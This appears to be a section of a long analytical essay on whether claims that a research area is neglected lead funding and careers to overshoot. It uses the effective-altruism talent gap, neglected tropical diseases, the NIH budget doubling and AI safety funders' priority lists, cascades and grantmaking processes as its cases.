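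The original definition had referred to "a type of talent, X", but people dropped the X when they shortened the claim to a slogan. The article had also made an exception for the campaign against factory farming, which had plenty of volunteers but too little money to employ them. *EA doesn't have a talent gap* later made the same objection more generally and argued that people should compare gaps cause by cause.

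The episode was therefore mostly a misreading of the claim, but the misreading did lead too many people to apply for some jobs. An extra application from an able generalist for a junior job at a well-known organisation did very little good, and people spent months applying that they could have spent on other things. The shortage of experienced managers and machine-learning researchers may well have been as bad as Todd said. That shortage can even add to the surplus of junior applicants, because an organisation with nobody to train and supervise new staff will turn away good juniors.

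An outsider can't judge how much overshoot there was from the number of rejected applicants. They would need to know how good the best rejected candidates were and whether someone with a little management capacity could have given them useful work.

Changes in funding were harder to predict. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, Todd looked back in 2021 on his forecast that funding would outgrow the number of people able to use it. A couple of years earlier, he had wondered whether the trend was reversing, because no new donor on the scale of Open Philanthropy's main backer had appeared. Then donors' fortunes grew as their investments rose sharply. In late 2022, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX suddenly removed one of the community's biggest sources of money. When a few people hold most of the wealth behind a field, its balance of money and people can change much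 faster than anyone can train for a new career.

This claim is only partly comparable to a call for funding, because it influenced people's career choices rather than how money was spent. A funder that backs a crowded area loses some of its budget, but a graduate who gives up another career for a job that does not exist bears the loss alone. In its recent appeals, Coefficient Giving at least names a particular job, that of grantmaker, and says what happens when it goes unfilled, which makes the appeals easier to check than a general call for talent.

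### Neglected diseases

Advocates for research on the diseases of poor countries have long used the word "neglected", with considerable success. In 1990 the Commission on Health Research for Development, an independent international group, estimated that about 5% of the world's spending on health research went to the problems of developing countries, which suffered about 93% of the years of life lost to early death. Campaigners later spoke of a "10/90 gap", meaning that 10% of the money went to 90% of the need.

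The 5% figure probably understates what poor countries received, since people there also get cancer and heart disease and benefit from research that others pay for. But the gap was too wide for any reasonable correction to close.

Individual diseases had been called neglected earlier. According to *The process of building the priority of neglected tropical diseases*, Kenneth Warren introduced the term "great neglected diseases" in 1977, using "neglected" to mean lacking international funding and support for research. Warren worked with the Rockefeller Foundation, so here too the claim and some of the money came from the same source.

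The phrase "neglected tropical diseases" dates from a 2005 meeting in Berlin. One of the people involved recalled that the organisers first thought of them as tropical diseases of neglected populations. The organisers felt they could not criticise health ministries for neglecting their own people, so they applied the word "neglected" to the diseases instead. G8 leaders adopted the phrase in 2008.

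Campaigners defended the label "neglected tropical diseases" by comparing aid with need. *MDGs and NTDs* sets the diseases' share of health aid, 0.6%, against the amount of illness and death they cause. The United Nations' development goals for 2015 had named HIV and malaria and grouped the rest as "other diseases", so the new label also gave these diseases a name of their own.

In 2012 Bill Gates joined the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the chief executives of major drug companies in London to announce a large expansion of support for 17 neglected tropical diseases. Molyneux (2012), in *The 'Neglected Tropical Diseases'*, called the label a "brand identity". The WHO's list has since grown to 21 diseases. A label that attracts money gives people a reason to want their disease on the list, though the WHO may have had good medical grounds for each addition.

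*Rethinking neglected tropical diseases* credits the term with directing money to these conditions, but questions whether it is a fair name for them. The term probably did help, but the Gates Foundation rose and health aid in general expanded greatly in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the money was due to the label.

### Counting the money for neglected diseases

Before 2008 a donor who wanted to know which of these diseases got the least research had almost nowhere to look. Separate surveys covered HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, each with its own methods, and most other diseases had no figures at all. The Gates Foundation therefore paid for a yearly survey named G-FINDER. Moran, Guzman and colleagues (2009), in *Neglected Disease Research and Development*, described how the first one worked:

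- Seventeen experts agreed on 30 diseases and 127 combinations of disease and product, such as a malaria vaccine, that needed new investment.
- Funders entered each grant they had paid out in 2007 and chose its disease, type of product and stage of research from fixed lists.
- Promises of future money did not count, and neither did estimates.
- Staff compared what funders said they had paid with what recipients said they had received, and checked every grant above $500,000, apart from those of the NIH, the American medical research agency.

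Some of the survey's rules were meant to exclude irrelevant spending. Rich countries spend heavily on HIV drugs for their own patients, so the survey counted HIV drug research only where it served needs specific to poor countries, such as versions for children. Without that rule, HIV would have looked even better funded. AI safety has a similar problem, since a company may improve a model's reliability for its customers and call it safety research.

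The survey has now run long enough to show what happened to the total and to its division:

| Year of spending | Total | Share for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | just over $2.5 billion | nearly 80% |
| 2017 | $3.5 billion | 70% |
| 2023 | $4.17 billion | about two-thirds |

The 2017 figures come from *Public health round-up*, and the 2023 figures come from Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), the latest full G-FINDER report among these. The table makes the growth look larger than it was. American consumer prices rose by nearly half between 2007 and 2023, so $2.5 billion in 2007 equals about $3.7 billion in 2023 dollars. The survey also reached more organisations over time.

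Spending has been falling since its peak in 2018. By 2023 it was nearly $650 million lower, mostly because inflation reduced what the money could buy. PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) reports a further fall of nearly $97 million in 2024, which would leave the total at a little under $4.1 billion if the two organisations adjust for inflation in the same way.

The falling share of funding for the three big diseases is also misleading. HIV, malaria and tuberculosis still received 80% of the 2023 money that funders assigned to a particular disease. Their share of the total fell because more of the money was no longer tied to any one disease. This untied money, about a sixth of the total, includes funding for research that could help with several diseases at once, which had risen nine years in a row. Supporters of the smaller diseases and defenders of the current funding could each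 cite whichever percentage in the report suits them.

The least-funded diseases gained little from the growth. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a nonprofit drug developer, pointed out that three of its main concerns, leishmaniasis, Chagas disease and sleeping sickness, together received 4% of the money in 2018, the record year, while mycetoma, a disfiguring infection, received $0.9 million. *Shortfall in research funding for the most neglected diseases* (Tanguy, 2021) put the share of the most neglected diseases at 8.5% in 2019. Spending on the diseases on the WHO's list fell for a fourth year running in 2020, to $328 million, according to DNDi's *Research funding shortfalls threaten progress for neglected patients* (2022). In 2023, trachoma, an eye infection that can blind people, received no research money.

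A claim that a broad category is neglected can attract money that goes mainly to its best-known members. The same could happen in AI safety if a funder responded to a shortage of "theory" or "evaluations" by giving most of the money to the two or three best-known groups.

An unequal division can still be reasonable, since HIV, malaria and tuberculosis kill far more people than mycetoma does. Better evidence that the money was poorly divided in 2007 is that pneumonia and diarrhoeal illnesses together received less than 6% of it, though they did about as much harm as those three diseases. Trachoma may have received nothing because doctors already have an effective antibiotic, and in many places the difficulty is getting it to people.

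Some of the shifts in funding between diseases do look like correction. Impact Global Health found that funders often cut back once regulators had approved a product. Vaccine spending fell both because malaria vaccines succeeded in trials and because HIV vaccines failed. In both cases funders were reacting to evidence about what additional money could achieve, because there was less left to discover after the successes and discovery looked harder after the failures. Tuberculosis funding rose as a promising vaccine entered its expensive final trials.

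The need has also changed. According to WHO figures in allAfrica's *Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases Requires Sustained Action* (2026), 1.41 billion people needed treatment or prevention for the diseases on WHO's list in 2024, 36% fewer than in 2010. Treatment programmes account for much of that decline, and a new drug is somewhat less valuable when there are fewer patients.

Other changes in funding had little to do with what research could achieve. Dengue funding fell by 28% in 2017, to $32 million, then rose close to a record by 2023, largely because companies became interested as climate change brought the disease nearer to rich countries. Drug companies' total spending on neglected diseases fell from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks*, and several large firms left infectious disease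 research because it paid badly. American budget cuts reduced governments' share of funding to a record low of 63% in 2023. A big rise in philanthropy, mostly from the Gates Foundation, made up most of the shortfall.

The survey did not prevent any of this, and could hardly have done so, because a donor can know exactly how little funding trachoma gets and still prefer to fund malaria. The figures were also late, with 2007 spending published in February 2009 and 2023 spending in January 2025. The original survey left out commitments, so it didn't show funders what others had already promised. Impact Global Health now adds announcements of future funding, which brings the data closer to what funders seem to need under the delay model.

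AI safety researchers would find it hard to copy the survey in full. Health researchers can compare spending on a disease with the deaths and disability it causes, but nobody can say how much harm each AI risk will do. Drug companies agreed to report their spending by disease, including staff costs, although two of the largest gave no figures in the first year. AI companies would have to agree to similar reporting before a survey could cover most AI safety work.

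### Doubling the American medical research budget

The other medical case involved much more money and a much less specific claim. In the late 1990s, American scientists and their supporters in Congress argued that the NIH was turning away too much good research. Congress responded by doubling the agency's budget, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. After that, the budget grew more slowly than the cost of research.

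According to NIH figures, about 30% of applications for research project grants succeeded both in 1998, before the agency's budget doubled, and in 2003, when the doubling was complete. The rate then fell to 20% by 2006 and to about 17% by 2013.

One explanation resembles the engineering cycle. Universities expected the money, built laboratories and hired people whose salaries depended on future grants. Laboratories take years to plan and scientists take longer to train, so many of the new scientists were ready to apply for grants just as funding stopped growing. Applications nearly doubled between 1998 and 2006.

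That is probably part of the story, but simple accounting explains a good deal as well. The NIH pays a typical grant in yearly instalments over about four years, so most of any year's budget is already promised. The money available for new grants is:

new grants = money released by grants that end + growth in the budget

Suppose an agency has a budget of 100, and grants worth 25 end each year. If the budget grows by 15, the agency has 25 + 15 = 40 for new grants. If the budget then stays at 115 the next year, it has only 25. Money for new grants falls by more than a third in one year, although nobody has cut the budget and the number of applicants hasn't risen.

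Applicants can lower the success rate further by sending more proposals. If 100 scientists each send one proposal a year and the agency funds 30, the success rate is 30%. If tougher competition leads them to send three every two years instead of two, the agency receives 150 a year and funds 20% of them, even though the number of scientists and grants hasn't changed. The average grant also became larger, so doubling the money did not double the number of grants.

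Politics also mattered, because Congress chose to stop the growth and had other claims on its budget. A university that built a laboratory in 2001 may have made a sensible bet on what Congress would do that turned out badly. That differs from ignoring other universities' plans, although both leave a laboratory without a grant.

To the extent that there was an overshoot, it was in people and buildings. A low success rate doesn't show that there was also too much money. If proposals in 2006 were about as good as those in 1998, an agency that funded only the best fifth was rejecting better projects than before, and another dollar would have done more good. The fall in success rates therefore supports a complaint about careers better than a claim that medical research had too much money.

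When advocates cite rejected applications as evidence of a shortage, a bigger budget can produce more of the same evidence. The extra money attracts more applicants, and soon there are more rejected proposals to cite. In 2006, as in 1998, the NIH's supporters could truthfully say that the agency was turning away good science. Anyone who uses the Alignment Project's 800 applications to argue for a bigger fund should expect that fund to attract more than 800.

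The NIH is thousands of times larger than FLI's programme was, and American universities depend on it to pay staff whom they can't easily move to other work. AI safety researchers have more job options in industry. A philanthropy that sets aside the full amount of each grant at the start also avoids having instalments on old grants use up the money for new ones, though if it funds many new groups in the same year, they may all apply for renewal at the same time.

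### What the corrections had in common

FLI's grants come closest to a correction, followed by the shifts between medical products. In both cases, someone could assess particular pieces of work and decide to stop funding. FLI's panel had a fixed sum and a ranked list of proposals, so reviewers could see which proposal the last dollar would fund. Health funders could reconsider a vaccine when trial results or approval decisions came in. AI safety research has few results as clear as a failed trial, so its funders depend more on someone reading the weakest proposals carefully.

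The damage in the talent and NIH cases came from many people each making a long commitment based on a general claim. An applicant in 2018 did not know how many others had read the same article. A dean planning a laboratory in 2001 knew that other universities were building too, but could not know when Congress would stop increasing the NIH budget. In both cases, the people who made the claim had little control over the response, and those who acted on it were harmed most when it went too far.

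Some claims were also more precise than others. FLI asked for proposals on a subject and had a budget for them. "Talent is scarce" and "medical research needs more money" didn't specify how much would be enough. The campaign for neglected diseases was in between. It named the diseases but never said how much research each of them needed, and 46 years after Warren coined his phrase, funding for the least-funded neglected diseases was still close to zero.

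Concentrated funding made every case less stable. Musk paid for most of FLI's programme, Congress sets the NIH's budget, and a few large donors decided whether effective altruism was short of money. Devex's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns* described the same dependence in medicine. One large funder can avoid the confusion of many small ones acting separately, as FLI and Open Philanthropy did in 2015 by sharing a panel. But if a large funder changes its plans, a whole field can be left with more people than it can pay.

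These four cases are also the famous ones, in which people responded to a claim on a large scale. Many other experts must have called an area neglected and been ignored. Some of them were probably right, and their areas would be the best place to learn what harm a shortage does when nobody corrects it.

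## Do AI safety funders copy one another?

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy shared a review panel and jointly funded the winning projects. Most of today's funders decide separately, but they can see each other's calls for proposals and grants. If a funder enters an area only because others have, the area gets more money even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

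The funders' published priorities differ too much for them to have copied each other's entire lists. But several funders share advisers, grantees or money, so their judgements are less independent than they appear from the lists.

### How an information cascade starts

Two 1992 economics papers showed how sensible people can end up copying one another against their own evidence: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. People in these models copy because other people's choices are evidence about what those people know, not because they want to fit in.

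Suppose a research area is equally likely to be a good or a bad use of money. Each funder privately reviews some proposals, and its review is right 70% of the time. Funders decide one after another, seeing earlier choices but not the reviews behind them. A funder that finds the evidence evenly balanced follows its own review.

1. Funder A gets a favourable review and enters the area.
2. Funder B also gets a favourable review and enters. An unfavourable review would have kept B out, so everyone can now infer that both reviews were favourable.
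3. Funder C gets an unfavourable review. It cancels out one of the two favourable ones, which leaves a 70% chance that the area is good. C enters.
4. Funder D knows that C would have entered whatever its review said, so C's choice tells D nothing. D is in the same position as C was, and enters too.

Every later funder reasons as D did, so 20 funders could back the area because of two favourable reviews, even if the other 18 were unfavourable.

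If the area is bad, the chance that A and B both get favourable reviews is 30% × 30%, or 9%, and the chance that both get unfavourable ones is 49%. If their reviews disagree, the next two funders are in the same position as A and B were. The cascade therefore leads funders to back the bad area in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16%, however many funders join. If nine funders reviewed the area separately and took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 10% of the time, and adding more funders would reduce the error further.

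Banerjee's example is a choice between two restaurants. Common opinion slightly favours restaurant A. Of 100 diners, 99 have private tips that B is better, but the one with a tip for A chooses first and picks A. The second diner's tip for B and the first diner's choice of A cancel out, so she follows common opinion and picks A too. Everyone after her does the same.

Cascades are fragile because so little evidence supports them. In the example with funders, publishing just one unfavourable review would make the next funder's decision depend on its own review again.

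The model fits AI safety funding only partly. Diners in Banerjee's example enjoy their meal just as much if others choose the same restaurant, but a late funder may find the best projects already funded. Funders also choose how much to give, and a small grant can reveal doubts that a yes-or-no choice would hide. Most importantly, funders can ask each other for their reasons, so a cascade is most likely when a funder sees only that a rival has made a grant and how large it was.

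### Agreement without copying

Funders may make the same choice because they know the same facts or find the same things easy to judge. According to UK AISI's alignment team, researchers struggle to tell which problems most need solving next, so they turn to problems that are appealing in theory or easy to test and neglect others that matter more overall. Funders with the same difficulty would favor the same kinds of problems even if they never looked at each other's grants.

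Shared advisers are harder to notice. One example is Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, which developed many of the techniques of AI control. He is one of the experts who advise the Alignment Project, according to UK AISI. He also co-wrote the Irregular and RAND security agenda and gave feedback on the O'Brien survey, and Open Philanthropy has funded Redwood. The survey, Open Philanthropy's call and the Alignment Project's agenda all include AI control.

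Control may deserve its place on all three lists. O'Brien and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and staff at the UK institute have also endorsed it. But a new funder who counted the lists as three independent opinions would be overconfident, because one small organisation had some connection with all three lists.

Funders' internal scores would help to separate these explanations. A funder in a cascade overrules its own reviewers to follow other funders, while one that responds to the same facts as its rivals agrees with its reviewers. A funder that relies on a shared adviser may have no independent review.

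### Three lists compared

The table compares some of the survey's 76 ranked areas with the most similar subjects in the two funders' lists. A star marks one of Open Philanthropy's favourites, and a dagger marks an area where it set a high bar.

| Subject | Survey rank (of 76) | Open Philanthropy's 21 areas | Alignment Project's 11 areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception and hidden abilities | 3rd and 6th | Listed | Benchmark design and evaluation |
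| Monitoring and control | 4th and 15th | Star | AI control |
| Interactions between AI systems | 7th, 8th and 11th | No separate area | Nearest is economic and game theory |
| Testing and applying interpretability | 13th | Star for applications | Interpretability |
| Defences against backdoors | 36th | Star for backdoors | No separate area |
| Defences against jailbreaks | 51st | Star for jailbreaks | No separate area |
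| Mechanism design | 56th and 64th | No separate area | Economic and game theory |
| Theory of how training works | 74th to 76th | Listed, as inductive biases | Learning theory |
| New approaches to superintelligence | No direct equivalent | Dagger | No separate area, but theory comes first |

The two funders differ most over theory. Open Philanthropy discouraged all but the best proposals for conceptual work and new "moonshots", while the Alignment Project sought theorists. The Alignment Project published its agenda nearly six months after Open Philanthropy's call, so its staff had time to copy the call's priorities but chose others.

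Three of the survey's top 11 areas were on multi-agent safety, which was not a separate area among the 21 on Open Philanthropy's list. The difference is smaller than it looks, because two of the starred areas on that list touch on the subject. Control evaluations cover AI systems that collude against their overseers, and another area covers hidden meanings in the messages that models send each other.

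Both funders differ from the survey respondents on the theory of training. The funders asked for work on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to one solution when several would fit the data. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* explains that a model can do well on its training measure and still act unsafely in a new setting. Survey respondents ranked three closely related areas last, but only three people scored each area, and they were judging what $10 million could measurably achieve in two years. A funder with a longer horizon could reasonably disagree with them without having seen anyone else's list.

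These differences are good evidence against a single cascade across the whole field, but much weaker evidence that the funders judged independently. The Alignment Project's staff deliberately chose areas they thought others underrated, so other people's choices influenced the list even though staff were trying not to copy them.

The lists also divide the field differently, so funders may support the same work under different headings. A complexity theorist who studies AI debate would fit the Alignment Project's agenda, and might also have suited Open Philanthropy's control area, where staff particularly wanted tests of oversight methods such as debate. Surya Ganguli has received money through calls from both organisations.

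Funders could also be copying one another in what they leave out. The survey team's categories included 20 areas under fairness, ethics, accountability and privacy. Too few respondents rated these areas to rank them, and neither funder gave any of those subjects its own heading. Funders in this community may all have overlooked the same work. They may equally have decided that it has other supporters, or that it does little to prevent the disasters they worry about.

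### Sparse autoencoders, a possible fad

A single method is a better place to look for a fad than a whole research area, because it can rise and fall faster. Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, are a good candidate. They address the problem that one unit inside a language model often responds to many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum:

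internal activity ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + f₃ × d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern that researchers hope will match one concept, such as a particular city, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises using many patterns at once, so most f values are zero. According to Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, the long-term hope is to break a model's activity into understandable parts and then identify deception and other misbehaviour among them.

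Interest grew quickly after October 2023, when Anthropic published recognisable concepts its researchers had found in a very small language model. In 2024 the company did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published large sparse autoencoders that year, and Google DeepMind released a free set that outside researchers could study without training their own. The early results were a sound reason to try the method, but they showed mainly that people could make sense of the patterns it found. They provided much less evidence about whether anyone could use those patterns to make a model safer.

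By February 2025, Open Philanthropy was asking interpretability researchers to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders. Staff gave crowding as the reason, but elsewhere in the call for proposals they also wrote that interpretability had found few real-world applications and had rarely outperformed methods that ignore a model's inner workings. They gave a star to research that would put interpretability to practical use, but not to research on finding more features.

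Experts expressed similar doubts in the O'Brien survey, which closed in early March. They ranked "feature and circuit analysis", the area closest to this work, 60th, and disagreed about it more than about any other area except one. They ranked the validation and application of interpretability methods 13th, and it was among the five areas they agreed on most.

Later in March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. The autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a simpler tool that learns from labelled examples to recognise one pattern in the model's raw activity. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

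The test result is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders for tasks where good labels already exist. It does not settle whether the method is worth funding, because a sparse autoencoder might reveal something nobody had thought to look for, while a probe needs someone to decide what it should look for and collect examples.

The Alignment Project was still open to such work when it launched that July. UK AISI's *Interpretability* invites proposals to make sparse autoencoders cheaper to train and to deal with their known faults. One fault is that a pattern can have "holes", meaning that it fails to activate in some cases where its concept is present. This can happen because training penalises the use of many patterns. The page also suggests testing the method on superhuman chess programs, which may use concepts that people have no words for.

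One funder was asking for alternatives to the method while another, the Alignment Project, offered to pay for repairs to it. Both choices respond to evidence, and it would be hard to explain either by imitation. If the method can't be repaired, the Alignment Project will have wasted its money, but that wouldn't mean it had copied another funder.

Many researchers were still working on sparse autoencoders in early 2026. Shallow Review's page gives an estimate of 50 to 100 full-time equivalents, which would be 8–17% of a technical workforce of about 600, though that total comes from a different count. The page also lists 43 papers and other outputs, 12 of them co-written by Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team.

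Some of that output is critical of the method. The page lists *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* as both an output and a critique, so someone measuring enthusiasm by counting papers would count it as support. Work on other listed outputs probably began before March 2025, so the total is weak evidence of how researchers reacted to the negative results.

Open Philanthropy's request followed the evidence at least in part, and it came before the best-known negative result. Nobody can check whether spending changed as much as funders' requests did, because no public figures divide interpretability grants by method and several of the researchers Shallow Review names work at AI companies.

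The title of one critique on the page says the "bubble has popped", but the critique also describes the method as promising. The staff estimate shows no sign of a collapse, and evidence explains much of the change in opinion, so this was not a fad in the sense of a rise and fall that evidence can't explain. The rise is harder to judge, since the records don't distinguish a researcher who joined in 2024 because the results were impressive from one who joined because everyone else was joining.

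### One large funder and many small ones

Copying matters less in a field where one organisation supplies most of the money. Coefficient Giving provided roughly 70% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025, according to Manifund's figures. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the funders' shares. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equal funders that would make the field just as concentrated. For AI safety, that number is between about 1.7 and 2, depending on how the other 30% is divided, even though the field has many small funders.

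If Coefficient Giving's staff misjudge an area, most of the money is misallocated even if nobody copies them. Other funders add most when they are willing to back good applicants whom Coefficient Giving has turned down. If they treat its rejection as proof that a project is bad, those applicants can't get funding elsewhere.

Several funders support the same organisations. O'Brien and colleagues report that both Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn funded Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $919,000 for FAR.AI, which also receives general support from Coefficient Giving, and $572,000 for IAPS, the think tank behind the O'Brien survey. This overlap is poor evidence of copying, because an organisation may seek several funders so that no single one can control it, and each funder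 may have concluded independently that the work is good.

Some funders say they look for gaps. Longview, which makes grants and advises large donors, directed over $50 million in 2025. It says its AI team supported "underfunded priority areas" such as policy advocacy in the United States. Dickens separately singled out policy advocacy, but he and Longview's staff belong to much the same community and may have heard the same arguments.

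Longview's rules probably make its public fund more conventional than its private ones. The public fund collected $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants. Each grantee needs a public case for its work that appeals to a wide range of donors. This is fair to small donors who can't investigate projects themselves, but it favours ideas that many people already like. Longview's private funds, for people giving over $100,000, can support riskier or confidential projects.

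Longview also has a private fund for digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. In a comment on Longview's post, one reader doubted that recruiting people broadly into this subject would do much good, because most would work on near-term questions that he thought unimportant. The fund's manager replied that the necessary specialists barely exist yet, and estimated that about half the money goes to building the field. Longview is hardly copying other funders when it supports such a small and disputed subject, but the reader could still be right that broad recruitment would do little good.

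### One pool or several panels

The Alignment Project combines money or other support from 16 named backers, including philanthropies, investors, AI companies and agencies of three governments. Coefficient Giving is not among them. Applicants can therefore get an assessment separate from Coefficient Giving's, but the project's backers have agreed to work largely through one agenda and one selection process.

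Pooling has advantages. Applicants fill in one form, and two backers are less likely to fund the same experiment by accident. Small backers with no alignment specialists can rely on reviewers who know the subject, which is sensible if the reviewers' judgement is better than their own. A shared fund also avoids the overfunding that can happen when several funders separately try to close the same gap.

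UK AISI's alignment team adds that researchers can work on many parts of the alignment problem in parallel if someone maps how the parts depend on one another. It proposes mapping them by sketching safety cases. A safety case sets out the claims, arguments and evidence that would show that a system is safe, so a sketch can reveal a missing step that no single researcher has a reason to work on, which a large pool of funding could then pay for.

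The main drawback of a single pool is that applicants get fewer chances. Suppose a good but unusual proposal has a 30% chance of approval from any one panel. With four independent panels, it has a 76% chance of at least one grant, compared with 30% from a single pool. Separate panels also let more bad projects through. A weak proposal with a 10% chance at each panel has a 34% chance of at least one grant from the four.

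Separate panels suit early research, where missing an important idea usually does more harm than funding a small project that fails. But four panels require about four times as much reviewing as one, and the benefit shrinks if they all consult the same expert. The Alignment Project keeps some independence by letting each backer score applications by its own criteria. How much this helps depends on how often a backer supports a project that the others would reject.

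Organisations in this field also often turn to the same few experts. Zico Kolter, for example, is one of the Alignment Project's advisers and chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the project, about a fifth of the pool, according to AISI. Kolter was already an adviser when the fund opened, months before OpenAI joined, and nothing suggests that he influenced any grant.

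### Putting a value on the next dollar

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to combine several people's judgements without requiring them to agree first. In 2025 it asked 12 recommenders to help distribute Tallinn's money through its S-Process. Six were on the Main Track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track.

Each recommender states how valuable the next dollar would be to an applicant, and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. For example, a recommender might value the first dollar to group A at 10 points, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to zero at $200,000. She might value the first dollar to group B at 6 points, with the value falling steadily to zero at $300,000. If she had $150,000 to divide, she would do the most good by giving A $100,000 and B $50,000, because another dollar would then be worth 5 points in either group.

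This comes close to asking for the marginal return directly. It also fixes a problem with ordinary claims of neglect by making the recommender say how much would be enough. The case for giving Group A more money weakens with each dollar and disappears at $200,000.

The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust the values they assign to them. Tallinn states how much he values deferring to each recommender, and software simulates many ways of delegating his money among them. The fund adds an imaginary thirteenth recommender, whose values are the average of everyone else's. Tallinn can make some final changes. Recommendations in the 2025 round totaled $34.33 million.

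The tracks often recommended very different amounts. Of the 88 recommendations in the announcement, only nine include money from all three tracks, and 33 include money from just one. The Freedom Track recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation, while the Main Track recommended $12,000. SecureDNA, which works on biosecurity, got $1,423,000 from the Main Track and $77,000 from the Freedom Track. A single committee deciding by majority might have rejected both groups.

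The largest gap is for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with $46,000 from the Main Track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track. This gap is a less reliable sign of disagreement, because two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI and may have stayed out of that decision. Recommenders may also have suggested a small sum for any organization only because they expected others to fund it.

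The imaginary recommender helps applicants that many recommenders like but few put at the top of their lists. It accounted for $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000, far more than any of the three tracks, as one would expect for an organisation with that kind of support. The process can therefore fund such applicants as well as projects with one enthusiastic supporter.

These features protect disagreement better than a single shared score would, but they don't make the recommenders independent. Discussion lets people correct mistakes and share facts, but it can also lead them to defer to whoever speaks first or most confidently. Banerjee suggested that a group might do better if some of its members had to rely only on their own information. The fund could get some of that benefit by saving the values each recommender assigned before the discussion and comparing them with the final ones.

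Of the 88 recommendations, 82 were for work that had already received a speculation grant, a quick payment made before the main round ended. Approval for a speculation grant guaranteed that recommenders on every track could consider the application. If recommenders know who has received these grants, they may take them as a sign of quality, much as later funders in a cascade do with earlier funding.

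Tallinn's trust in the twelve recommenders also had a large influence on how much each one's judgement counted. The three people on the Freedom Track directed an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to recommend similar amounts, of $2–4 million each.

Over a quarter of the recommended money, about $9.7 million, also depends on what other donors do. This money is pledged as matching funds, which means Tallinn adds to outside donations at an agreed rate, up to a limit. The fund introduced matching partly to make recipients less dependent on it. But if he matches donations dollar for dollar, someone who gives $1,000 decides where $2,000 goes, and a group that other donors ignore gets none of the matching money.
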